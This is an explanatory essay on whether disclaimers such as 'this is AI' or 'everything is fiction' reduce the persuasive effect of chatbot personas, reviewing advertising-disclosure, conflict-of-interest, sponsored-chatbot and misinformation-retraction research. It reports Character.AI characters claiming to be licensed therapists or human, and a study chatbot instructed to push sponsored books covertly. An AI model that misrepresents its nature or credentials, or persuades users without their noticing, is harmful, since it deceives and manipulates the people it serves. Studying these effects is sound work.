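# Do disclaimers cancel the persuasive effect of AI personas and role-play?

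## What a disclaimer is and why it might cancel persuasion

A disclaimer is a notice that tells people something about a message's source, purpose, truth or reliability to change how they take it. Disclaimers appear on paid newspaper articles, manipulated videos, and films that mix fact with invention. They now also appear on chatbots, most of which run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and generate replies by predicting what comes next. Companies attach these notices, and lawmakers increasingly require them, partly in the hope that people who know what they are dealing with will be harder to sway.

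Suppose a user of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters that other users have made, spends an hour telling a character named Therapist about a quarrel with her sister. The chat begins with a banner, whose older wording Techopedia gives as "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" She reads and believes it. By the end of the hour, she is still sure that her sister has always resented her, and she decides not to go home for the holidays. We can't tell from one conversation whether the banner made her less sure than she would have been without it or had no effect.

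She was talking to a persona, a character with a name, manner and history that a language model plays. The creator of a character supplies a name, a description and some example dialogue. According to the Commonwealth of Kentucky's (2026) lawsuit against the company, the model then predicts what the persona would say next from this definition and the chat so far. The banner is fixed text from the company, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that the replies will agree with it. Often they do not. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to regulators, describes tests of the platform's most popular therapist character, which had logged more than 46 million interactions. The character claimed to hold a counselling licence and promised confidentiality. The testers then made their own character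 and wrote in its description that it had no licence, but it still supplied a North Carolina licence number. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips reports asking another character on the platform in November 2026 whether it was human and receiving a reply that began "Yes, I am."

So the user reads one short text that calls the conversation fiction and much more text that presents it as real. According to Kentucky's complaint, more than 20 million people use the platform each month. The company's announcement of its bankruptcy sale, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the platform will keep running under a new owner.

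### Five kinds of disclaimer

People use the word "disclaimer" for notices that have little in common. Five kinds matter here.

| Kind | What people learn from it | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Who or what produced the message | "This is AI." |
| Intent disclosure | What the message or system is trying to get them to think or do, and for whom | "This chatbot is trying to win your vote for the bond measure, and the campaign pays for it." |
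| Falsity warning | That a specific item is false or fabricated | "The mayor never gave the speech in this video." |
| Simulation notice | That a character, scene or performance is made up | "Everything this character says is fiction." |
| Reliability caveat | That a system can make mistakes or is no substitute for a professional | "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." |

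Someone can have any one of these pieces of information and lack the rest. A source label doesn't show whether the message is true, since both machines and people can be right or wrong. An intent disclosure doesn't show this either, since the car may be as good as the salesman says. A reliability caveat applies to every answer, so it doesn't help a reader tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The simulation notice is the hardest to interpret, because fictional characters can say true things. A made-up doctor can give sound advice about drinking water, so a reader who accepts that the doctor is fictional still has to decide whether to believe each thing the doctor says. Only the falsity warning identifies a particular claim and gives a reason to reject it entirely.

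A disclaimer may fail to reduce a message's influence even when readers reason well, because learning that a machine wrote a good argument is a weak reason to reject it.

Real notices often combine several kinds of disclaimer. Character.AI's terms of service, in the version ConductAtlas archived, start with a source label ("not a real person"), followed by a simulation notice ("Treat everything it says as fiction") and a reliability caveat against relying on the chat as fact or advice. The company also announced an extra note on characters whose descriptions include words like "therapist" or "doctor", according to the news article *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. A study of a combined notice can measure its total effect but can't separate the effects of its parts.

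American law has mostly settled on the source label. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared state laws on companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. All twelve laws require providers to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI. Some require the notice at the start, others repeatedly during long conversations. Several also bar providers from letting a chatbot pass as a mental health professional. This changes what the character may say, whereas a disclaimer only adds a comment to it.

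### Four outcomes

"Influence" is just as loose a word, because the user with the sister might change in four ways. Her opinion of the source might change, so that she thinks less of the Therapist character as a counsellor. She might come to believe a factual claim the character made, such as that most family rifts heal by themselves within a year. Her attitude towards her sister might become colder. Her behaviour might also change, and she might stay away for the holidays.

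A label can change how people judge the source of a message without changing how they judge the message or whether they intend to act on it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent. Their ratings of the advice itself did not change, and neither did their intention to use it or share it. If the experiment had measured only competence, disclosure would have seemed to reduce the advice's influence.

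The same survey lists studies that did find a penalty for AI authorship. In one, participants liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI rather than a health authority. In another, they judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. But people can call an argument unpersuasive even after it has changed their views. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, cite earlier work in which ratings of political content did not reliably match how much it persuaded people. They therefore measured support for a policy before and after people read about it, and found that the label made no significant difference to the change in support.

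Someone who says she would share a message has not yet shared it, so her stated intention is at best a proxy for her behaviour.

### What it means to cancel an effect

To say that a disclaimer "cancels" persuasion is to make a claim about three groups of people. One group sees the message without the disclaimer, one sees it with the disclaimer, and one never sees the message at all. The residual share is the part of the message's effect that remains when the disclaimer is present:

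residual share = (labelled group − unexposed group) ÷ (unlabelled group − unexposed group)

Suppose researchers measure support for a policy from 0 to 100. Support averages 50 among people who see no message, 60 among those who see the message without a disclaimer, and 57 among those who see it with one. The message adds 10 points without the disclaimer and 7 with it, so the residual share is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7, which means the disclaimer removed 30% of the effect.

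A share of 0 means that the disclaimer cancelled the effect, and a share of 1 means that it did not change the effect. If the labelled group averaged 46, the share would be −0.4, because people would have overcorrected and ended up less favourable than if they had never seen the message. If the group averaged 62, the share would be above 1, because the disclaimer would have strengthened the message. The share is calculated separately for each outcome, so a disclaimer may leave 0.2 of the effect on belief and 0.9 of the effect on attitude. The share is unreliable when the message hardly persuades anyone even without a disclaimer, because a small error in measuring that small effect can then change the share a lot.

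Many experiments leave out the unexposed group. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled groups is enough to show whether the disclaimer made a difference, but not what share of the effect it removed. Suppose the averages are again 60 without the disclaimer and 57 with it. If the unexposed group would have averaged 57, the disclaimer cancelled the whole effect. If it would have averaged 30, the message raised the average by 30 points without the disclaimer and 27 with it, so 90% of the effect survived.

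Gallegos and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after the message, which partly makes up for the lack of a group that saw no message. This comparison assumes that opinions would not have changed without the message. That assumption is fairly safe when people read a text on an obscure policy in one sitting, but not when they use a companion chatbot for a month, because loneliness, mood and opinions change for many reasons over that time.

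### Reading the statistics

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, the message has an effect of d = 0.5 and the disclaimer reduces it by d = 0.15. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the message's effect, a simple comparison needs about 64 people in each group, but detecting the disclaimer's effect takes about 700 in each. An experiment can easily be large enough to detect the message's effect and far too small to detect the disclaimer's.

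Preregistration guards against researchers measuring several outcomes, such as belief, attitude, trust and sharing, and then building the paper around whichever one changed. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, its key features are that researchers post their design and analysis plan before they see the outcomes, and afterwards report every analysis they planned. Gallegos and colleagues measured four outcomes and named policy support as the main one in advance.

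The equivalence test matters most for this subject because so many of the results are failures to find a difference. Suppose the labelled group scores 3 points below the unlabelled group, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences that fit the data) from 7 points below to 1 point above. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 7 of the message's 10 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent. He recommends stating beforehand the smallest effect worth caring about, then testing the result against lower and upper bounds set by that effect. If both tests are significant, the true effect is probably too small to matter. In medicine, such bounds can be based on what patients notice. *Making 'null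 effects' informative* reports that patients with back pain begin to feel "slightly better" at a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale.

The conclusion depends heavily on where the bounds are set. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* set them at 0.6 standard deviations to check that versions of a test took people similar amounts of time. In the persuasion example, 0.6 standard deviations would be 12 points, which is more than the message's whole effect, so a disclaimer could cancel that effect completely and still be judged to have made no difference.

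Researchers have to show that the labelled group is equivalent to the unlabelled group to establish that a disclaimer does nothing, and to a group that never saw the message to establish that a disclaimer cancels it.

### The premises of the case for disclaimers

The argument for disclaimers is that people will make allowances if they are told what they are looking at. This sounds like common sense. The full argument has six premises.

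1. People notice the notice.
2. They understand it.
3. It tells them something new.
4. It makes them want to discount the message.
5. They are able to discount it.
6. The discount lasts.

A disclaimer fully cancels persuasion only if all six premises hold, and small losses add up. Suppose nine in ten of the people who reach each step pass it. About 53% then pass all six. If the message loses its whole effect on them and keeps it on everyone else, the residual share is 0.47, even though no single premise failed badly.

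Much of the public argument concerns the first two premises. The Consumer Federation of America calls the notices on character platforms inconsistent, short-lived and insufficient. This is an advocate's judgement, not a measurement, but better design could fix the problems it describes. Problems with the third premise are harder to fix through design. The user in the opening case already knew that Therapist was a program, so a larger banner would not have told her anything new.

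The fourth is about motive. People who open a role-playing app usually come for the fiction and may not want to distance themselves from it. An AI label also need not make a message less convincing. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether the label would suggest expertise and make the text more convincing, and they suggest that logical, fact-based writing may be credible whoever the author is.

A person who wants to discount a message may still fail to do so, because she has to guess how far it moved her and then move back by that amount. If it moved her from 50 to 60 on a scale and she estimates its influence at 3 points, she will settle at 57, believing she has corrected for it. In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed attempts to forewarn people about biasing information. The passage that Econlib (2010) quotes from them describes seemingly contradictory results,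 with awareness removing the unwanted influence in some studies and people adjusting too little in others.

The last premise requires a banner at the start of a chat to keep working throughout the conversation and after the user closes the app. Character.AI seems to have doubted that it would, since it promised a notification after an hour of chatting, according to Futurism. State laws that require repeated notices also rest on the assumption that reminders help.

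The following sections test these premises, starting with advertising that looks like journalism, where readers must first notice the label.

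## Labels on advertising disguised as editorial content

Native advertising is paid content made to look like the editorial content around it. For example, a bank might pay a newspaper to run an article about mobile banking in its news layout, with a small label such as "sponsored content" near the headline. Often that label is the only sign on the page that the article is an advertisement. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, requires these labels to be clear and prominent.

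Disclaimers ought to have a fair chance of working on native advertising, because readers can learn something from the label. A reader may have no idea that a bank paid for an article about banking apps, whereas almost everyone who opens a chatbot already knows that it is a machine. Readers also have a lifetime of practice in discounting advertisements.

### Whether readers notice

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, showed 800 American adults a web page with a 515-word article called "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", the original of which Bank of America had sponsored. Most participants saw the article under a label. The researchers varied the label's wording ("partner content", "sponsored content" or "paid advertisement from" the bank), its look (small pale grey type or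 large type on a red box) and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it. Afterwards they asked participants whether the page contained any advertising and, if so, where it was and why they thought so. They counted anyone who pointed to the article itself as having recognised it as advertising.

Only 9% of readers recognised the article as an advertisement. Clearer labels raised recognition from 3.4% with "partner content" to 12% with "paid advertisement", and from 5.5% with the grey type to 11% with the red box. Even with the plainest wording, 88% of readers did not identify the article as an advertisement. The true recognition rate may be somewhat higher because, as Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge, some people may have thought that the question about "advertising" meant only banners and boxes. Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognise the advertisement.

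Readers can fail to recognize an advertisement because they never look at its label, or because they look at it and draw no conclusion. Two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, described in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, help distinguish these causes. In the first, 17 of 242 readers (7%) identified the advertisement. Readers were seven times as likely to identify it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used phrases like "brand voice" or "presented by". In the second, which used eye tracking, 40% of participants looked at a label at the top of the page, 60% at one at the bottom and 90% at one in the middle of the text. Wojdynski and Evans found that these differences helped explain why participants recognized the advertisement more often with some label positions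 than with others.

Only 17% of the readers in the eye-tracking experiment recognised the advertisement. If each label position had about the same number of readers, about 63% looked at the label, so at least seven in ten of those who looked did not recognise the article as advertising. Matthew Binford and colleagues found a similar problem with political advertisements on Facebook. Their 120 participants looked at the platform's new labels, which named whoever had paid for the advertisement, but the wording did not help them understand who that was.

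All of these experiments showed people the advertisement directly. On a real news site, readers first choose a headline, which often has its own label. Krouwer, Poels and Paulussen (2019), in *Exploring readers' evaluations of native advertisements in a mobile news app*, had 24 users of a Dutch news app scroll through its home page and think aloud. The app set the sponsored headline on a grey background with the words "Sponsored by" and the advertiser's logo, and most of the users recognised it as an advertisement. The sample is tiny, and people probably pay more attention when talking to a researcher than when reading the news on their own. Still, the result suggests that recognition depends partly on design, and that a publisher who wants readers to recognise an advertisement can get much more than 9% of them to do so.

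### From recognition to resistance

To predict how readers respond once they notice a label, most of this research relies on the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is people's recognition that someone is trying to persuade them, and their beliefs about how and why. For example, a reader enjoying a blog post about hiking boots might recognize from a label that the post is an advertisement.

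1. **Cue.** She sees "#spon" at the end of the post.
2. **Recognition.** She concludes that the post is an advertisement.
3. **Inference about motive.** The company wants to sell boots and the blogger wants the company's money, so the post may well leave out the blisters.
4. **Coping response.** She decides what to do. She might argue with the claims, discount them or stop reading, or she might carry on because she needs boots.

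Once the reader recognises the post as advertising, the blogger's cheerful story about a wet weekend in the hills looks like a sales technique. Friestad and Wright call this a "change of meaning". It depends on experience, because people learn to recognise persuasion from earlier encounters with it and can miss it in an unfamiliar format.

The model's last step is coping, which is broader than resistance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) points out that coping includes analysing and interpreting a message and need not end in rejection. Researchers therefore distinguish conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is knowing that something is an advertisement and what it is for, from attitudinal persuasion knowledge, which is distrusting or disliking it.

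Readers can recognize an advertisement without distrusting it. In *To disguise or to disclose?* (2017), a University of Antwerp online study of 290 people, readers who noticed the label were more aware that they were reading an advertisement, but they did not distrust it more or rate it lower. Featuring the brand heavily in the text did not make readers more aware that it was an advertisement, but it did make them more distrustful, and they then thought less of the advertisement, the brand and the news outlet. Perhaps the feeling of a hard sell put these readers off, and a label alone does not produce that feeling. The study could have missed a modest effect of the label, though. Even with the sample split evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if that effect was about d = 0.33 or larger.

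Amazeen and Wojdynski did find that readers who recognised the advertisement thought less of the publisher, rating its credibility 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who did not recognise it. They also viewed advertising in general less favourably and, unexpectedly, journalism more favourably. Only about 65 readers recognised the advertisement, and they differed from the others in age and education, so recognition may not have lowered their opinion of the publisher. In any case, thinking less of a newspaper for running an advertisement is different from thinking less of the bank or of mobile banking.

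People can also cope with an advertisement by looking away from it. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) tracked the eyes of 152 Instagram users scrolling through a mock feed of 29 posts, eight of them real advertisements. They spent an average of 7.5 seconds on a sponsored post and 7.8 on an ordinary one. People who looked early at the "Sponsored" label, or at a button such as "shop now", often spent less time on the rest of the post. This is limited evidence that the label makes people look away. Only 24 of the researchers' 128 tests were significant, compared with about six expected by chance, and more of the 24 involved the button than the label. People also chose where to look first, so those who looked early at the label may already have been warier of advertisements.

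In interviews afterwards, some of these users said they had noticed the labels only late, and some said they had felt misled. Others had recognised the advertisements and were quite happy with them. One said, "If I like something, I do not care if it's an ad."

### The average effect across studies

Eisend and colleagues combined 61 papers, which drew on 57 separate data sets and almost 279,000 respondents. The studies compared people who saw a disclosure with people who did not, and covered product placement on television and in films as well as sponsored articles, blogs and posts. The results are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column converts them to Cohen's d with the formula d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.

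| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure (r) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.257 | 0.53 |
| Resistance (scepticism, critical processing) | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of source or message | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 |

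Disclosures have a medium effect on what people know and a small one on what they feel. About 59% of people who did not see a disclosure liked the brand more than the average person who saw one, compared with the 50% expected if disclosure had no effect. Disclosure accounts for about 1% of the variation in brand attitudes. Its effect on intentions, the outcome closest to behaviour, was barely distinguishable from zero, even though that estimate drew on by far the most respondents.

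The meta-analysis can support the claim that labels slightly reduce goodwill towards a brand. However, none of these figures shows what share of the advertisement's persuasive effect remains, because the averages do not include people who never saw the advertisement.

Few people notice the labels, but that may not explain why the labels have so little effect on brand attitude. Eisend and colleagues compared samples in which everyone was aware of the disclosure with the remaining samples. The correlation between disclosure and recognition was 0.396 in the fully aware samples and 0.209 in the others. The effect on brand attitude was no larger in the fully aware samples, at −0.075 compared with −0.113, and the difference was not significant. The comparison is rough, because only 11 of the 89 estimates for brand attitude came from fully aware samples, but it suggests that getting everyone to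 notice a label would make people better informed without making them much harder to persuade.

The researchers then fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. Disclosure raised recognition, and both disclosure and recognition raised understanding of the intent to persuade. Recognition had no significant overall effect on brand attitude (−0.023), but understanding had a substantial negative effect (−0.326). Recognizing an advertisement seems to have little effect on brand attitude unless the person also thinks about what the advertiser wants.

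In the model, disclosure lowers brand attitude mainly by raising understanding, and the effect shrinks along the way. Disclosure raised understanding by 0.257 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of understanding was associated with a brand attitude 0.326 lower. Multiplying the two gives −0.084, and the model's smaller paths bring the total to −0.077. Each effect is respectable by the standards of psychology, but the combined effect is weak. The link between understanding and brand attitude may not be causal, because the experiments assigned disclosures at random but did not assign understanding. People who already dislike a brand may be quicker to see through its advertising.

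People who recognised the advertising remembered the brand better, presumably because the label drew their attention to it. The correlation with recall was 0.319 when the disclosure named the brand, as in "Brand X gave me this product so I could try it out", and about zero when it did not. A label meant to protect people from advertising can therefore help the advertiser by making the brand more memorable.

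Some disclosures worked better than others:

- **Wording.** Disclosures that mentioned the intent to persuade had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding, compared with 0.203 for the rest. The word "advertising" about doubled the effect on recognition. Neither kind of wording had a significantly larger effect on brand attitude.
- **Timing.** Disclosures that came after the content had a correlation of −0.348 with brand attitude, compared with −0.048 for those that came earlier. They also did far more damage to credibility.
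- **Age.** Adults recognised advertising more often when they saw a disclosure, but children and adolescents hardly did (0.300 compared with 0.019).

The timing result is surprising because publishers and platforms usually put their notices first. A person who learns only at the end that she has been reading an advertisement may feel deceived and reconsider what she read. An early label may be forgotten by the time the sales pitch arrives, or may make the whole piece seem honest. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in their products, media and participants, so timing may not be the real cause. Eisend and colleagues also found that the effect on brand attitude had shrunk over the years.

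### Disclosures that make a source look honest

People learn something from a disclosure about both the message and the person who disclosed. If a blogger volunteers that a company gave her the boots she is reviewing, readers may reasonably trust her more for admitting it, and then believe what she says about the boots.

*Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* (2023) reports an experiment in which 133 people read a sponsored blog post. The disclosure made readers more likely to recognize the post as advertising, which increased their distrust and lowered their opinion of the brand and their intention to buy. It also made the post seem more transparent, which reduced distrust and raised brand opinion and intention to buy. If, for example, a disclosure lowers brand attitude by 0.10 through recognition and raises it by 0.08 through transparency, researchers who measure only the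 total will find a drop of 0.02 and conclude that nobody reacted. With 133 participants, the sizes of the two effects are very uncertain, but opposing reactions like these would help explain why so many studies find little or no effect.

More detail can strengthen the favourable reaction. Krouwer and Poels tested four kinds of disclosure on 453 people and found that detailed ones seemed more transparent than standard lines such as "partner content", and that this made the advertisement, the advertiser and the news media more credible. The experiment compared labels with one another, so it doesn't show that a detailed label works better than no label. What the label discloses probably matters too. In *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes*, an experiment on product reviews, people found a reviewer who disclosed receiving a free product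 about as acceptable as one who disclosed nothing. Reviewers who disclosed a payment or a sales commission did worse, although the differences were not systematic.

The influencer industry has taken up this argument. MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads*, a 2026 trade press article, quotes industry representatives who suggest that viewers take a disclosure as a sign of "credibility and legitimacy", though they have an obvious interest in saying so. The article also cites a 2025 meta-analysis in the *Journal of the Academy of Marketing Science* that found no significant direct effect of sponsorship disclosure on marketing outcomes. This result is equally consistent with the two reactions roughly offsetting each other and with most followers ignoring the label.

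### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

The experiments so far hold the message fixed and change only the label. In practice, the writer also knows about the label and may write differently because of it. This possibility matters because virtually every policy on conflicts of interest in medicine, finance and accounting includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*.

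Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied how disclosing a conflict of interest affects both advisers and the people they advise. One participant estimated the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for an accurate guess. Another gave advice, and in the conflicted version of the game gained if the guess was too high. Only some of the people guessing were told about this conflict. Those who were told generally did not discount the advice enough, and advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more.

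The researchers give two reasons for the exaggeration. One is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has given fair warning feels entitled to exaggerate. The other is strategic, because an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice will exaggerate to compensate.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors combine. A jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict of interest suggests $24, and the listener, who is a little cautious, guesses $22. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $28. The listener now takes off $4 instead of $2, which feels sceptical enough to her, and guesses $24. She noticed the disclosure, understood it and acted on it, but her guess is now $4 too high instead of $2. The disclosure has raised the residual share from 1 to 2 because the labelled group received a stronger message.

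In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain and colleagues (2011) examined licensing and strategic exaggeration and concluded that both can lead advisers to give more biased advice. Not every laboratory has found that disclosure backfires. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the harm. They doubt the more encouraging results because, they argue, disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In practice, a doctor paid to consult for a drug's maker usually believes in the drug. Cain is defending a finding he helped establish, but the point about realism is fair.

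Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) also used the coin-jar task, but with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several classes of drugs, including generic versions. After a 2012 federal law required drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors, the average payment hardly changed, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Any effect these laws had seems to have come at least partly from changes in what doctors and companies did, rather than entirely from warier patients.

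A company that deploys a language model might allow a more convincing character or more aggressive selling because users have been warned, even though the model itself has no conscience for a disclosure to relieve. An experiment that shows everyone the same replies, with and without a notice, can't detect this change in the company's behavior.

### A sponsored chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a label on an adviser of this kind. Across two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when the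 researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to pick them.

Another group talked to the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some products and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored." Most readers of native advertising get less disclosure than this. Even so, 55.5% of the group chose a sponsored book. The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant.

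The residual share can be estimated here as (55.5 − 26.8) ÷ (61.2 − 26.8), or 0.83, with the neutral chatbot as the comparison group, and as 0.86 with the 20% expected by chance. The standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval for the disclosure's effect from a decrease of about 12.5 points to an increase of 1 point, which corresponds to residual shares of roughly 0.6 to 1. The disclosure may have removed anywhere from none to about a third of the chatbot's influence, but it did not come close to cancelling it.

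Part of the problem was again that people did not notice the bias. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased and which products it had favoured, and scored the share of their answers that were right, with zero for anyone who saw no bias. The average was 17.9% without the disclosure and 35.1% with it, even though the labels had been on the screen throughout. The researchers suspect that people saw the word "Sponsored" but did not connect it with the chatbot's advice.

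Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and they could change their decision after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along. Most people who had first chosen to keep their book still kept it.

Changing the chatbot's instructions made more difference than the disclosure. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without being noticed, the share choosing a sponsored book dropped to 40.7%, over 20 percentage points lower than with the openly persuasive version. Participants in this group were also the least likely of anyone who faced a persuasive chatbot to realise what it was doing.

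## Information that keeps its influence after people learn it is false

Most readers in the native advertising experiments never connected the label with the article, so the results cannot show whether people can discount a message when they want to. Studies of retracted information come closer to testing this. Participants learn that a particular statement is false, and most can say so when asked. Many still use the statement in later reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

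### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named the effect in a 1994 article built around a story about a warehouse fire, which they had adapted from a 1988 experiment. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, in which 64 students each read a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page, without turning back to earlier pages.

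1. **Claim.** In the fifth message, most students learned that a storage closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A control group learned that the closet was empty.
2. **Retraction.** A police investigator then reported that the closet had been empty all along. Some students read this in the very next message, others near the end of the booklet.
3. **Delay.** The students summarised the story and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task.
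4. **Questions.** They answered ten questions about facts in the story and ten that required them to draw inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" Two last questions checked whether they had noticed a correction.

The inference questions did not mention paint or gas. A student who had completely stopped believing the claim could blame the building's structure or the stationery stored there. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers in which students assumed someone had stored flammable materials carelessly.

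| | Closet always empty | Immediate retraction | Later retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that assumed careless storage | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Mentions of paint or gas as if present | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Students who recalled the retraction | n/a | 91% | 100% |

Students who had read the claim and its retraction blamed careless storage about three times as often as students who had never read the claim. Forgetting cannot explain this, because nearly everyone recalled the retraction and the pattern was the same without the few who did not.

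A student who reads the retraction late has already used the paint and gas to explain the fumes and explosions, and may fail to find and undo all those conclusions, while a student who reads it immediately has hardly any to undo. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that people return to the claim and draw new conclusions from it after learning that it is false.

A repeat of the experiment found the effect again, but smaller. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, ran the 1994 version online with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Guessing would give the retracted cause 15 of the 60 points. People who had never read the claim gave that cause 15.8 points, and people who had read both the claim and the retraction gave it 21.7. The difference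 was d = 0.69 (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29), less than half the original experiment's 1.52.

The effect can disappear when researchers use a different control group. Laurent and colleagues describe a study by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, in which the control group read a retraction that mentioned the paint and gas but had never read the original claim. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as the other participants did. Perhaps the mention alone was enough to influence them. Or perhaps the retraction had worked, and anyone explaining an explosion will think of gas cylinders once someone mentions them. Researchers can't always tell from a written answer whether a person believes something or merely has it in mind.

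### Why a retracted claim survives

One possible explanation is that people understand events by building a mental model of what happened and why. A reader of the fire story builds one in which careless storage led to the explosions and the fumes. The retraction removes that cause, so the model no longer explains the explosions. On this account, people tolerate a contradiction more easily than a missing cause, so they keep relying on the retracted cause because they have no other.

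As expected, people refer to the paint and gas much less when the correction gives a replacement cause by adding that investigators found arson materials. However, Johnson and Seifert later asked participants to think up other causes themselves after reading the retraction, and this did not help. People apparently need to receive the replacement as part of the story.

The other explanation is about memory. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes two processes. A question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind automatically, because the claim is familiar. Recollecting that an investigator withdrew the claim takes effort and sometimes fails. This would explain how students could report the retraction accurately and still ignore it when answering questions about explosions, since only a question about corrections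 prompts them to recall it.

In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, 612 people rated true and false statements, learned which were which, and rated them again. Belief correlated with memory of the corrections at 0.51 immediately afterwards and 0.82 a month later. The correlation does not prove that forgetting restores belief, because people who never accepted a correction may also be more likely to forget it.

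If a false claim keeps its influence because it is familiar, a correction could do harm by repeating it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that few participants had seen before. People who saw only the corrections did not have stronger misconceptions than people who saw nothing. A notice that repeats a false claim to reject it therefore seems fairly safe.

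The two explanations lead to different predictions about warnings. If the gap is the whole problem, a warning should achieve little, because it supplies no replacement cause. If the problem is retrieval, a warning before the story could help a reader mark the claim as false when the retraction arrives and search her memory more carefully before she answers. A warning after the story could help only with the search, because she has already read the story.

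### General and specific warnings

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested warnings with a story about a minibus accident. In five groups of 25, 125 students read the story as 14 messages. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home. Others described passengers struggling to get out of the bus and up an embankment. Four of the groups read in the eleventh message that, according to the police, the passengers were not elderly.

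Two of these groups had read a warning before the story began. One read a general warning that the media sometimes publish without checking facts, and was asked to read carefully. The other read a specific warning that described the continued influence effect and gave two examples: the lasting belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and jurors' use of evidence that a court has ruled inadmissible. Students in this group were also asked to answer "without relying on any outdated information".

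Another group read no warning, but their retraction replaced the false detail with a new one, that the passengers were college hockey players coming home from a victory party. After a 15-minute break, everyone answered questions such as why it had been hard to get the passengers out. The researchers counted references to old age or frailty, up to a maximum of 20.

| What students read | References to old age | Residual share |
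|---|---|---|
| Claim, never retracted | 5.06 | 1 |
| Claim and retraction | 4.04 | 0.80 |
| General warning, claim and retraction | 3.36 | 0.66 |
| Specific warning, claim and retraction | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Claim and retraction with a replacement | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Specific warning, claim and retraction with a replacement (second experiment) | 1.04 | 0.22 |

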